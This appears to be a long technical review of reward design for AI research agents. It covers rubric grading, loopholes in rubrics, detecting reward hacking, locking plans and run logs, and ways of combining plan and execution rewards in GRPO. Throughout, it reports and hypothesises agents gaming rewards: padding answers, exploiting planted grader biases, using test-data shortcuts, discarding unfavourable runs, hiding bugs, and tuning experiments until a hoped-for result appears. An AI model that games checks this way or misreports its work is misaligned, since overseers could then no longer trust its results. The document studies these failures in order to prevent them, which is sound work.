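In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, items of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the response to avoid something, such as a false claim, carried 8.6%. Responses met 27.6% of the first kind before training and 42.5% after, while the figure for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

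Among responses to the same question, longer ones tended to meet more of the items that reward content (a correlation of 0.53), but length was almost unrelated to meeting the items that require avoiding something. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't train another policy on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

The effect on quality was large even with the stronger grader. Comparing medical responses from before and after training, the panel preferred the trained policy for 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original for 78.4% without it. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

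The earlier rubric for the sycophancy experiment has the same bias, since eight of its ten items reward something the plan contains. The other two require exactly one primary measure and analysis, and exactly one interpretation of each possible result, so an agent can lose credit by adding more. The budget gate limits how many training runs the agent can propose, but the agent could still add secondary analyses, extra test sets and general promises about controls without exceeding the budget.

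A word limit prevents the most obvious form of padding, but a policy can still fit more components into the same space. In the co-scientist study, plans became more complicated even though they stayed within 750 words.

### Stronger graders

Replacing the grader with a stronger one had the largest measured effect on grading errors. In medicine, it reduced the exploitation rate at the end of training from 65% to about 20%. When overall quality was judged on a seven-point scale without the rubric, the decline shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The original models still won most of these comparisons, because a better grader cannot penalize faults that the rubric leaves out.

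Stronger graders are also expensive to run on every response, and they may bring less improvement for experiment plans, since even capable models approved many unsound proposals in SoundnessBench. A developer could use a cheaper grader for most training steps and a stronger one for regular checks, as the co-scientist researchers did.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can look for loopholes in a rubric before the policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a response that meets every rubric item but has a serious defect. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response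 now loses credit and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Much of this gain came from the search for loopholes. When the system wrote ordinary responses instead of deliberately flawed ones, the figure fell to 72.8%.

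Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and benchmark. This is evidence that the repaired rubrics are better, but the response pairs did not come from policies that had been learning to exploit the rubrics for hundreds of steps.

For the sycophancy experiment, an attacking model might add the missing control to the precise plan but run it on only ten questions. The plan would get full marks for the control, although ten questions are too few to tell whether the model being tested has started to contradict users who are right. A repaired item would require enough questions to detect a specified increase in these contradictions. Experts could review the repairs, since each comes with an example of a plan it should reject.

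### Leaving out items at random

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric gaming as overfitting to a single version of the evaluation criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by leaving a new random 30% or 50% of the rubric items out of the reward at every step. They leave out the same items for all responses to a question, so GRPO can still compare them.

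This makes it harder for a trick that satisfies a single item to earn a steady reward. Let d_k be a response's weighted lead over its group's average on item k, and let f be the probability of leaving out each item. The response's lead on the remaining items then has:

mean = (1 − f) Σ d_k

variance = f(1 − f) Σ d_k²

Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single item, and another leads by 1 point on each of four items. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal from a trick that raises the score on only one item. The researchers offer this as the intuition behind the method and have not shown that it explains the results.

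GPT-4o-mini graded the policies' answers to medical and science questions during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded answers as a check. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the policy with 8 billion parameters. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Items left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
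| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The late scores improved by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the peaks hardly changed, and in science every version fell far below its peak. A developer who stopped ordinary training near the peak would have a better policy than one who left out half the items and continued to step 600. Leaving out items at random slows the damage from training too long, but it doesn't replace a reliable way to decide when to stop. The results for smaller policies were mixed, and each condition had only one training run.

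Rubrics often contain several items that reward nearly the same thing. If two such items each have a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time, so the same trick still earns credit the other 75%. Leaving out similar items together improved the results further in both fields and at every policy size. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the responses in a group made gaming worse than it was under ordinary training, and lowered the medical score from 28.2% to 27.0%.

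For experiment plans, a developer would probably leave out only judged items. Gates have to apply to every plan, and a program that calculates statistical power doesn't make the grading errors this method is meant to counter.

### Negative items

Negative rubric items subtract credit for faults. They could penalize a plan for including a comparison with too little statistical power to be useful, claiming a benefit that it never measures, or proposing a run that no stated conclusion depends on. These penalties would give the agent a reason to leave out weak or unnecessary parts of a plan.

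There is little evidence yet of how well negative rubric items work. All the items in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had positive weights, and they suggest adding negative ones as future work. They found a smaller loss of quality on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. But they used HealthBench only to test a policy trained on other rubrics, so the result doesn't show that negative items reduce gaming.

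Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that somebody also has to write the negative items. Listing what a good plan should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. For experiment plans, developers could start with faults that reviewers already look for, such as unequal tuning, and add others that experts find during training.

### Detecting when gaming begins

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, the reward was still at or near its highest at the last check, although the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

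They therefore developed a signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses to each question, and measure how probable the policy finds each token of those responses with and without the rubric:

Gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is usually negative, because the rubric makes these responses more likely. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. When the gap stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric describes, even if its reward is still rising. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the step where the panel's score peaked. A developer could calculate the same gap for a research agent's plans, but nobody appears to have tested whether this works.

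In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward to study how gaming starts. They added a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In one run, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 47.4% after training without a bonus.

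The researchers knew which feature to look for, so they could estimate when gaming began. They then built an AI agent to find this point from the training logs alone, without telling it about the bonus. The best version came within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the gaming developed gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed gaming altogether in three runs. Each run had only one planted bias, and the mixture of biases in an ordinary grader would probably be harder to detect.

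Gaming began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones, probably because rewarding good responses also reinforced the feature. Phrases such as "based on a power analysis" and "as a positive control" probably also appear more often in good experiment plans than in bad ones at first. A developer could track how often these phrases appear and have experts check whether the plans that use them still contain the calculation or control mentioned.

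## Scoring the execution without rewarding the result

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good experiment. An agent could plan 12 training runs per condition and report only the best eight, or plan a positive control and never run it. In Registered Reports, reviewers check for this at Stage 2 by comparing the finished study with the approved plan. A grader could make the same comparison to set an execution-stage reward for a research agent. The grader has to see the results to do this, so the developer must make sure that a favorable result doesn't earn a higher score than an unfavorable one.

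### Items for the finished experiment

PCI Registered Reports has five Stage 2 criteria. The table proposes items for each, using the precise plan for the sycophancy experiment. Like the Stage 1 items, these items are untested as a set.

| Criterion | A program can check | A grader must judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2A: the data can answer the question | Whether each outcome-neutral check reached its pass mark | Whether the agent ran the checks as planned |
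| 2B: the hypotheses are unchanged | Whether the question, hypothesis and readings match the plan word for word | Whether the rest of the report presents a different aim |
| 2C: the agent followed the procedures | Whether the runs, settings and test questions match the plan, and whether the report includes every planned analysis | Whether the code implements the penalty that the plan describes |
| 2D: added analyses are labeled and sound | Whether every analysis that is not in the plan appears under an "exploratory" heading | Whether the added analyses are justified and informative |
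| 2E: the evidence justifies the conclusions | Whether the report uses the reading that the plan assigned to this confidence interval | Whether the summary or discussion claims more than the data support |

The plan lets a program score part of criterion 2E, which would otherwise seem to depend entirely on judgment. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −0.5 to 2.9 points. Under the precise plan, any reduction is then too small to matter, and a program can mark the item as failed if the agent reports a promising trend instead. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 points, the correct reading is "inconclusive", and an agent that reports this should get full credit. PCI never bases its decisions on how conclusive the results are.

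A report with no exploratory analyses should meet the 2D item automatically, so that the agent has no reason to add them for credit. PCI also warns authors not to base their conclusions entirely on unplanned analyses, and doesn't let them add unplanned studies at Stage 2.

A developer could adapt the earlier test, which used invented results, by swapping the labels of the two conditions in a finished experiment's data and rewriting the report to match. A 2-point reduction in sycophancy would become a 2-point increase, but the experiment would otherwise be the same, so both versions should get the same score.

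### Locking the plan and recording the runs

All of these checks need a copy of the plan that the agent can't edit. PCI requires the abstract of the final article to link to the registered plan and give its date. A training environment could store the plan outside the agent's workspace with a timestamp and a hash.

The locked files in *SlowLab* did not include the preregistration documents. The researchers recorded the hashes of those documents only afterward, from a version they had uploaded before the run. An agent's environment should lock the plan's text together with the code.

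The SlowLab researchers locked their analysis code later than the rest, while the experiments were running but before any formal scores existed. An agent might also need to see the format of its output files before finishing the analysis code. Locking the code late does little harm if the environment hides the test scores until then.

The environment also has to record every run. If the agent can start training only through a program that the developer controls, that program can log each run's seed, settings, code version and outcome, including crashes. Suppose the agent skips the tuning runs for the ordinary model, spends them on extra runs with the penalty, and leaves the three worst of those out of its report:

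| | Plan | Report | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs with the penalty | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Final runs without the penalty | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tuning runs with the penalty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tuning runs without the penalty | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The report matches the plan, and every column totals 30 runs, so only a comparison with the log exposes the problem. Leaving out the three worst of 15 runs would add about 0.7 points to the apparent reduction on average, even if the penalty had no effect.

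This comparison fails if the agent can train models elsewhere or alter the log. In the environment that Falck and colleagues built for replicating papers, agents have internet access and keys for several commercial models. The logs are in the agent's task folder, and the agent is told not to change them. Storing the logs where the agent can't change them would be safer.

An agent can still explore when every run is logged. Vaccaro argues that disclosure is meant to let readers evaluate a finding in light of everything the researchers tried. An environment could automatically attach the list of runs to the report.

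Abandoned experiments need a record too. When researchers withdraw an accepted plan, PCI makes both the plan and the reason public. In a standard Registered Report, researchers also can't withdraw just one of several planned studies. If a developer scored only the experiments an agent finished, the agent could avoid a low score by abandoning those that were going badly.

### When the agent needs to change the plan

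Suppose the agent has completed four runs in each condition when it finds a bug in the locked code. The penalty applies to all agreement, including agreement with users who are right. If the reward requires exact adherence to the plan, the agent earns the most by ignoring the bug and finishing the wrong experiment. If the agent can change the plan at any time, it can also replace the test questions after a disappointing result and call this a correction.

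PCI requires the editor's approval for changes to the plan. The editor is likely to approve a change quickly if it is scientifically essential and does not significantly increase the risk of bias. In the final article, the authors state what they changed, why, at what stage, and how they protected the study's integrity. Even a minor unapproved change can lead to rejection.

An environment could copy this procedure in four steps:

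1. The agent submits the proposed change, the reason for it and the evidence of the problem, such as a failed test of the code.
2. A grader that has not seen any results decides whether the change is necessary and whether it could favor one outcome.
3. If the grader approves, the environment locks a new version and keeps the old one.
4. The final report lists every approved change, and a program compares this list with the locked versions.

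PCI lets authors request changes until data collection ends, so they may already have seen some of their data when they ask. Unlike a journal, the environment can hide the test scores until every run is complete. The agent still needs to see the training logs, however, and the size of the penalty during training partly indicates how often the model endorses mistaken claims. Each change request should therefore list what the agent has already seen.

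Fixing the bug also uses part of the budget. The agent has to discard four runs with the penalty, which leaves enough for 10 valid runs per condition instead of 12. Power to detect a 3-point reduction falls from 94% to about 89%. If the agent loses reward for this, it has a reason to hide the bug. The developer could hold a few runs in reserve for repairs, or accept the smaller number of runs when the log confirms the reason. An approved change should not lower the score, but it should not raise it either, because a bonus would encourage agents to introduce bugs and fix them.

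Bugs that the agent finds after seeing the results are harder to handle. An agent that checks its code only after a disappointing result will fix the bugs that hide an effect and miss the bugs that create one. PCI lets authors leave a planned analysis out of the results only if they, the reviewers and the editor agree that it is severely flawed, and the authors must still mention it in the methods. A developer could have the agent report the planned analysis along with the bug, label the corrected analysis exploratory, and submit a new plan to confirm its result.

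### Failed controls and null results

A null result can look like a failed experiment, so the execution-stage reward has to distinguish the two. In the precise plan's positive control, telling the ordinary model to agree with users has to raise the endorsement rate by at least 10 points. If this instruction raises the rate by 35 points but the penalty has no measurable effect, the null result is a valid finding, and the agent should get the same score as if the penalty had reduced the rate.

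If the instruction raises the rate by only 2 points, the control has failed, and the agent should lose credit for 2A regardless of the main comparison's result.

If a check fails, the agent can still meet the other criteria by reporting that the experiment could not answer its question. If a failed check removed the whole reward, the agent would gain a lot by misreporting it. To prevent such misreporting, a program should calculate each check's result from the raw outputs instead of taking it from the agent's report.

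A check can also fail by chance. If the true rise and the pass mark are both 10 points, a sound experiment will fail about half the time. PCI's reviewers therefore ask whether a control that depends on a statistical test has a large enough sample of its own.

### A grader that can rerun the code

The closest trained system is Faraday, an agent that Falck and colleagues built to replicate published research. They removed individual results figures from 100 well-known papers to create 242 training tasks from machine learning and 68 test tasks from the use of AI in other sciences. The agent has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to recreate the missing figure by running experiments. It can run a smaller version of an experiment if the original needs too much compute. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that delegates the coding to a larger one, GPT-5.5.

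Another model writes a separate rubric for each task, and Faraday never sees it. The grader is also GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent. It receives the code and its history, a transcript of everything Faraday did, and the original figure. It has ten minutes to inspect the work and can rerun the code. It then scores the work from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, and the reward is the average.

| Dimension | What the grader assesses | Does the score depend on the published finding? |
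|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | How closely the figure matches the original | Yes |
| Claim reproduction | How well the results support the paper's claim | Yes, with some credit for admitting a mismatch |
| Implementation fidelity | Whether the experiment tests what the paper describes | Mostly not |
| Experimental effort | Whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power | Partly |
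| Scientific integrity | Whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat | No |

The first two dimensions make up 40% of the reward, so Faraday's training was not results-blind. Falck and colleagues publish three randomly chosen rubrics, which differ in how they treat a mismatch that the agent reports honestly. In the rubric for a comparison of two types of neural network, an agent can get full marks for claim reproduction even if a scaled-down experiment gives a different result, provided it says so clearly. In the rubric for a statistical method called boosting, the agent can admit some irregularities, but the expected shape must still dominate the figure.

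Scores for experimental effort also depend on the finding, though less obviously. One rubric gives full marks to an agent that notices the expected curve is missing and raises the learning rate or trains for longer until the curve appears. This is sensible when the agent is replicating a reliable result, because a missing effect usually means a mistake in the replication. In original research, the same rubric would reward the agent for adjusting the experiment until it confirmed the hypothesis.

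### What training changed

On the test tasks, Faraday scored on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. It beat both on 60% of the tasks. On the training tasks, its advantage came from visual fidelity, claim reproduction and experimental effort. It only matched Claude on implementation fidelity and scientific integrity, the two dimensions that depend least on the published finding.

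Some runs show more careful work. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular signal, but training failed at first. Faraday's coding tool tried to build the network by hand, and Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network toward the desired behavior and then chose a saved version that showed it. Falck and colleagues took such examples from the runs where Faraday had the largest lead, so the examples may not be typical.

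The grader's scores are fairly consistent but agree only weakly with experts. On ten tasks, the rank correlation between two gradings of the same attempts by the same model was 0.66, compared with 0.30 between two human experts and 0.19 between the grader and an expert. The researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the grader disagreed, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday to both other agents in 29 of 41 rankings, but those rankings covered only attempts that the grader had already scored much higher.

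Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterward may leave less room for reward hacking than a fixed test. They also hid the rubric to discourage gaming, but that may not be enough, since the policy in the co-scientist study learned to exploit its grader without seeing its rubrics.

The researchers also created ten tasks in which they changed a paper's claim, usually to its opposite, and rewrote the text and the original figure to match. In one, the altered paper claims that a standard part of the Adam optimizer is unnecessary. If the real finding is correct, an honest experiment should contradict the altered paper, so a high score for claim reproduction would be a bad sign. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on almost all of these tasks, but the published comparison gives only overall scores. Separate scores for each dimension would help show whether the agent had reported what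 it found or what the paper claimed.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that with more papers, some tasks would involve findings that do not replicate, so they would need graders that recognize this and agents that report it honestly. For original experiments, a developer could keep the dimensions for implementation fidelity and scientific integrity, which overlap with 2C, and replace those that depend on a known finding with items for 2A and 2E.

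### How often agents take shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use a shortcut that raises their score without improving their method. Seven agents attempted three kinds of prediction task, with instructions to get the best possible score on a visible test set. In two kinds, the test data overlapped with the training data, so an agent could partly look up the answers. In the third, the labels were random, so no legitimate method could do better than chance. A hidden test set without the shortcuts showed which gains were real.

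Two language models classified 57.1% of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was about 83% and 73% in the two tasks with overlapping data, and 16% in the task with random labels.

The judges also counted solutions that had overfitted the visible test set through ordinary optimization, so these rates do not measure deliberate cheating alone. In one task, agents could improve their predictions by averaging earlier results for the same user or device. This is reasonable if the same users or devices will appear again, and the basic instructions didn't rule it out.

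In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that named this and other kinds of overlap. The rule told agents to report the problem and not to keep any gain that depended on it. The rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while four of the other models showed no significant change.

Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56% with or without this step. An earlier pilot, with only three runs per condition, had suggested that telling agents to log their experiments might be enough to stop the cheating. In the main study, agents had to log their experiments under every condition, and most still used the shortcuts.

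The validity rule had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs, with and without the rule, in which the agent used a shortcut both times. With the rule, the share of agents that described the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that called it invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. But the agents still submitted the solution. If an execution-stage reward gave credit mainly for admitting problems, an agent could earn it by adding a warning to an experiment it should have fixed.

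Falck and colleagues also found that better instructions hardly improved the overall score. Claude Opus 4.8 used the grader's feedback to revise GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds. The final prompt contained many rules, including not to choose seeds or stopping points after seeing results.

Agents in both studies were trying to reach a better score or a known result, so they had a reason to take shortcuts. It is unclear how often they would do so if every honest result earned the same reward. They might still skip a control or copy numbers from one run to another to save effort, so the log matters even when the result doesn't affect the reward.

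The log can also contain evidence that is missing from the final code. In the task with random labels, both judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues report that the judges relied on the log in all 41, because the shortcut was not directly visible in the submitted code.

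## Combining plan and execution rewards in a training loop

A developer who scores a plan before the run and its execution afterward still has to combine the two scores into a training signal. The formula can affect whether a careful experiment earns the agent more reward than a lucky one. Nobody appears to have trained a research agent on such a combination. The closest evidence comes from agents that plan web searches, answer questions from documents or do simulated household chores. These tasks are not experimental research, and they have correct answers or clear goals that a grader can check.

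### Five ways to join the scores

Let P be the plan score, E the execution score and O the outcome score, which is 1 if the experiment finds the hoped-for effect and 0 if it doesn't. Consider three rollouts of the sycophancy experiment:

- **Careless positive** (P = 0.3, E = 0.9, O = 1): The agent plans one run per condition, does exactly that, and the penalty appears to work.
- **Rigorous null** (P = 0.9, E = 0.9, O = 0): The agent plans and completes a well-powered comparison and finds no useful effect.
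- **Broken promise** (P = 0.9, E = 0.1, O = 1): The agent submits the same rigorous plan, but stops after a few runs that look favorable.

| Reward | Careless positive | Rigorous null | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of P, E and O | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Average of P and E | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| P × E | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Gate: E if P is at least 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
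| In-principle acceptance: P if P is at least 0.7 and the agent follows the plan, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Averaging all three scores ranks the careless positive first and the rigorous null last, so the agent does best by putting little effort into the plan and hoping for a lucky result. Reducing the weight on the outcome helps, but the careless positive still beats the rigorous null whenever that weight is above about 0.23. If the outcome has weight w and the other two scores share the rest equally, the careless positive scores 0.6 + 0.4w and the rigorous null scores 0.9 − 0.9w.

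Leaving the outcome out of the reward ranks the rigorous experiment with a null result first. But if the reward is the average of the plan score P and the execution score E, an agent can still earn 0.5 by writing a perfect plan and never carrying it out.

The product removes this loophole, because a plan that isn't executed gets no reward. Raising P by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward if E is 0.9, but only 0.01 if E is 0.1. The agent may respond by planning only what it can carry out perfectly. A modest plan with P = 0.6 and E = 1 gets 0.60, while an ambitious one with P = 0.9 and E = 0.6 gets 0.54. The experiment's result can also affect the reward through E. If the grader tends to score execution 0.1 higher when the result is favorable, a plan with P = 0.9 gains 0.09.

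With the gate, the agent has no reason to improve a plan beyond the pass mark, since a plan that scores 0.7 earns the same reward as one that scores 1.0. Training would then produce many plans just above 0.7, where small grading errors decide whether a plan passes.

The last formula is modeled on in-principle acceptance. The developer fixes the size of the reward before the run and grants it only if the agent follows the plan. Once the results are known, the grader decides only whether the agent followed the plan, and a program can do most of that check by comparing the log with the locked plan. Following the plan should include making approved changes and honestly reporting failed checks.

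Under this formula, an agent that could resubmit a rejected plan would eventually get an unsound one approved by mistake. If the grader wrongly approves an unsound plan 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of approval. The developer should therefore score only one plan per rollout. The formula also gives the agent no reason to do more than the minimum needed to keep the reward, so the developer may want a separate reward for the quality of the execution.

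The risk of losing the whole reward could discourage ambitious plans too. If the agent can complete a plan worth 0.9 only 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.63. A simpler plan worth 0.75 that it can complete 95% of the time has an expected reward of 0.71. Approving necessary changes reduces this risk because the agent then keeps its reward when it runs into an unforeseen problem.

### Why a shaping bonus cannot make rigor pay

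A developer might keep the outcome reward and add a bonus for good plans to guide the agent. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when a bonus can speed up learning without changing which behavior is optimal. They cite a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving toward its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A research agent that earned a bonus for every good plan could similarly learn to write one plan after another and abandon them all.

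Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a rollout add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end is always zero, every rollout from the same start receives the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which behavior earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus guarantees this in every environment.

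The potential could be 0 before the agent writes its plan, P afterward, and 0 again when the experiment ends. The agent then gains P for the plan and loses it on finishing the experiment. With an outcome reward added, a careless plan with a positive result gets 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 1 and a rigorous plan with a null result gets 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0, so the careless plan is still 1 point ahead. For rigor to raise the total reward, the developer has to let the agent keep P, which changes what the agent is optimizing.

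Shaping can still be useful once the main reward favors rigor. An algorithm that learns to estimate future rewards can use the early bonus to improve the agent's planning without waiting for 30 training runs to finish. Ordinary GRPO doesn't benefit, because it adds up all the rewards in a rollout before the update, so the bonus and its later deduction cancel.

### How spread changes the weights

The weights in a reward formula don't determine how much each score affects training. If R = aP + bO, the advantage of rollout i in GRPO is:

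A_i = [a(P_i − mean P) + b(O_i − mean O)] / std(R)

The influence of each score depends on its weight (a for P, b for O) times its standard deviation within the group. A score that is the same for every rollout therefore contributes nothing, however large its weight.

The next table shows a group of four rollouts in which the plan has 90% of the weight and the outcome 10%.

| Rollout | P | O | 0.9P + 0.1O | Advantage | Advantage from P alone |
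|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.820 | +1.30 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.774 | −0.57 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.756 | −1.30 | +0.63 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.802 | +0.57 | −1.26 |

The two weakest plans get positive advantages because their results were favorable. The standard deviation is 0.03 for the plan scores and 0.5 for the outcomes, so the outcome has almost twice as much influence as the plan despite having one-ninth of the weight. This problem would probably get worse during training because plan scores become more alike as the policy learns to write good plans, while results still vary by chance.

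The same thing can happen between P and E. If all the plans in a group are similar but the agent follows only some of them, almost all of the training signal is about execution.

A gate can have a similar effect. Suppose seven plans in a group score around 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and an eighth scores zero because it exceeds the budget. The zero raises the group's standard deviation to about 0.28, so a difference of 0.05 between two good plans produces an advantage difference of only 0.18, instead of about 1.7 without the zero. The policy learns to stay within the budget but learns little about what separates the good plans.

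The developer could standardize each score separately within the group before combining them, so that the weights determine how much each score counts. But this would magnify trivial differences when all the plans are nearly equal. Dividing each score by a fixed number, such as its standard deviation over a large set of plans from before training, would be safer. The developer could also apply the plan score only to the tokens in the plan, and the execution score only to the tokens that carry it out, so that luck in execution can't outweigh the plan score.

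### Credit for the plan and for the execution

A rollout can earn a low reward because of its plan or its execution, but ordinary GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the policy wrote. If the reward is the product of the plan and execution scores, the broken promise earns only 0.09, so training would make its rigorous plan less likely even though the agent failed only in execution.

One solution is to run each plan several times. If R(j, l) is the reward for execution l of plan j, the two advantages are:

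- execution: A(j, l) = R(j, l) − average reward for plan j
- plan: A(j) = average reward for plan j − average reward for all plans

For example, suppose the agent executes a rigorous plan twice, for rewards of 0.81 and 0.09, and a careless plan twice, for 0.27 both times. The plans average 0.45 and 0.27, so the rigorous plan has an advantage of +0.09 and the careless one −0.09. The two executions of the rigorous plan have advantages of +0.36 and −0.36. Training then favors the rigorous plan and discourages the agent from departing from its plan.

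Wu and Lu (2026) used this method in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* to train a planner that coordinates other language models. The planner splits a task into subtasks, then decides how the other models should work on each one, for example alone, in a debate, or with one model reviewing another's work. For each task, the planner wrote eight ways of splitting it and eight collaboration plans for each split, and the system ran each of the 64 combinations once. Both levels of sampling are planning decisions, whereas a research agent would repeat the execution of each plan.

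The average score on eight benchmarks rose in steps:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both decisions together, with one reward | 48.5 |
| Decisions in two stages | 49.2 |
| Two stages, with information about how well the available models suit each subtask | 49.6 |
| The same, with separate advantages for the two decisions | 51.9 |

Separate credit produced the largest gain, 2.3 points. Wu and Lu don't show how much these averages vary between training seeds, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller gains are. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

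This training used about 410,000 executions. If each were a sycophancy experiment with 30 training runs, the total would be about 12.3 million runs. Even a single task with 64 executions would need 1,920 runs.

The developer could execute each plan fewer times, but the comparison between plans would become noisier. Suppose two plans differ by 0.1 in their true average reward, and the rewards from repeated executions of the same plan have a standard deviation of 0.2. The better plan then gets the higher average score only 64% of the time with one execution each, compared with 84% with eight each.

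With a results-blind plan score, the training loop needs far fewer executions because the grader can compare plans without running them. The loop then runs plans only to train the agent to follow them and to find out whether they are feasible.

### Estimating credit instead of repeating runs

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that running several rollouts from every decision point takes too much compute for long tasks, so they trained a model to estimate future rewards instead. At each turn, their agent decides whether to keep its current subgoal or choose a new one, then takes an action.

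The training method compares what happened with what the model expected at two levels. For a subgoal that lasts n turns, the difference is:

reward during the subgoal + γⁿ × expected reward at the next subgoal − expected reward when choosing this subgoal

For a single action, it is:

reward for the action + γ × expected reward from the next state − expected reward from this state with this subgoal

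The advantages are weighted sums of these differences over later steps. At the last action before a new subgoal, the method uses the expected reward at the next planning decision, which connects the two levels. Peng and colleagues prove that this makes the variance of the action advantages no higher than in the standard method, assuming the expected rewards are exact.

They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same prompt for every method, Peng and colleagues report these success rates:

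| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.8% |
| PPO, a standard method that also estimates future rewards | 81.3% |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state | 91.1% |
| HiPER | 95.3% |

Part of the improvement came from the prompt. Asking for explicit subgoals raised PPO's success rate from 68.2% to 81.3% with the same training method. Each figure is an average of three seeds. HiPER's lead over PPO is more convincing than its 4.2-point lead over GiGPO, which could be due to chance if the published ± figures are standard deviations.

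For a research agent, the model that estimates future rewards would have to learn from completed experiments, which are expensive. The developer should train this model only on execution scores, because outcome scores would make the reward depend on the results again.

### Training the planner and the executor separately

The developer can also separate the two skills by training them at different times. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, did this with an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Its plan is a graph that shows which searches feed into which intermediate summaries, and which summaries feed into the final report. The reward for the plan is:

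R_plan = V × (0.40C + 0.30S + 0.30G)

V is 1 if the graph is valid and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a gate. C measures how well the plan covers a rubric for the question, S measures the quality of the searches, and G measures the structure of the graph. The reward doesn't depend on the final report. After training the planner, the researchers fixed it and trained the part that writes the report, using:

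R_answer = 0.5X + 0.5Y

X measures how well each summary covers the points the plan assigned to it, and Y measures the quality of the final report and how much of the summaries it uses.

The researchers compared this with training both parts at once on a single reward for the final report:

| Test | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger model only | 36.3 | 39.1 | 63.8 |
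| Both parts at once, one reward | 37.1 | 38.3 | 66.9 |
| In stages, separate rewards | 41.8 | 42.0 | 71.4 |
| In stages, without the reward for graph structure | 34.1 | 35.8 | 66.3 |
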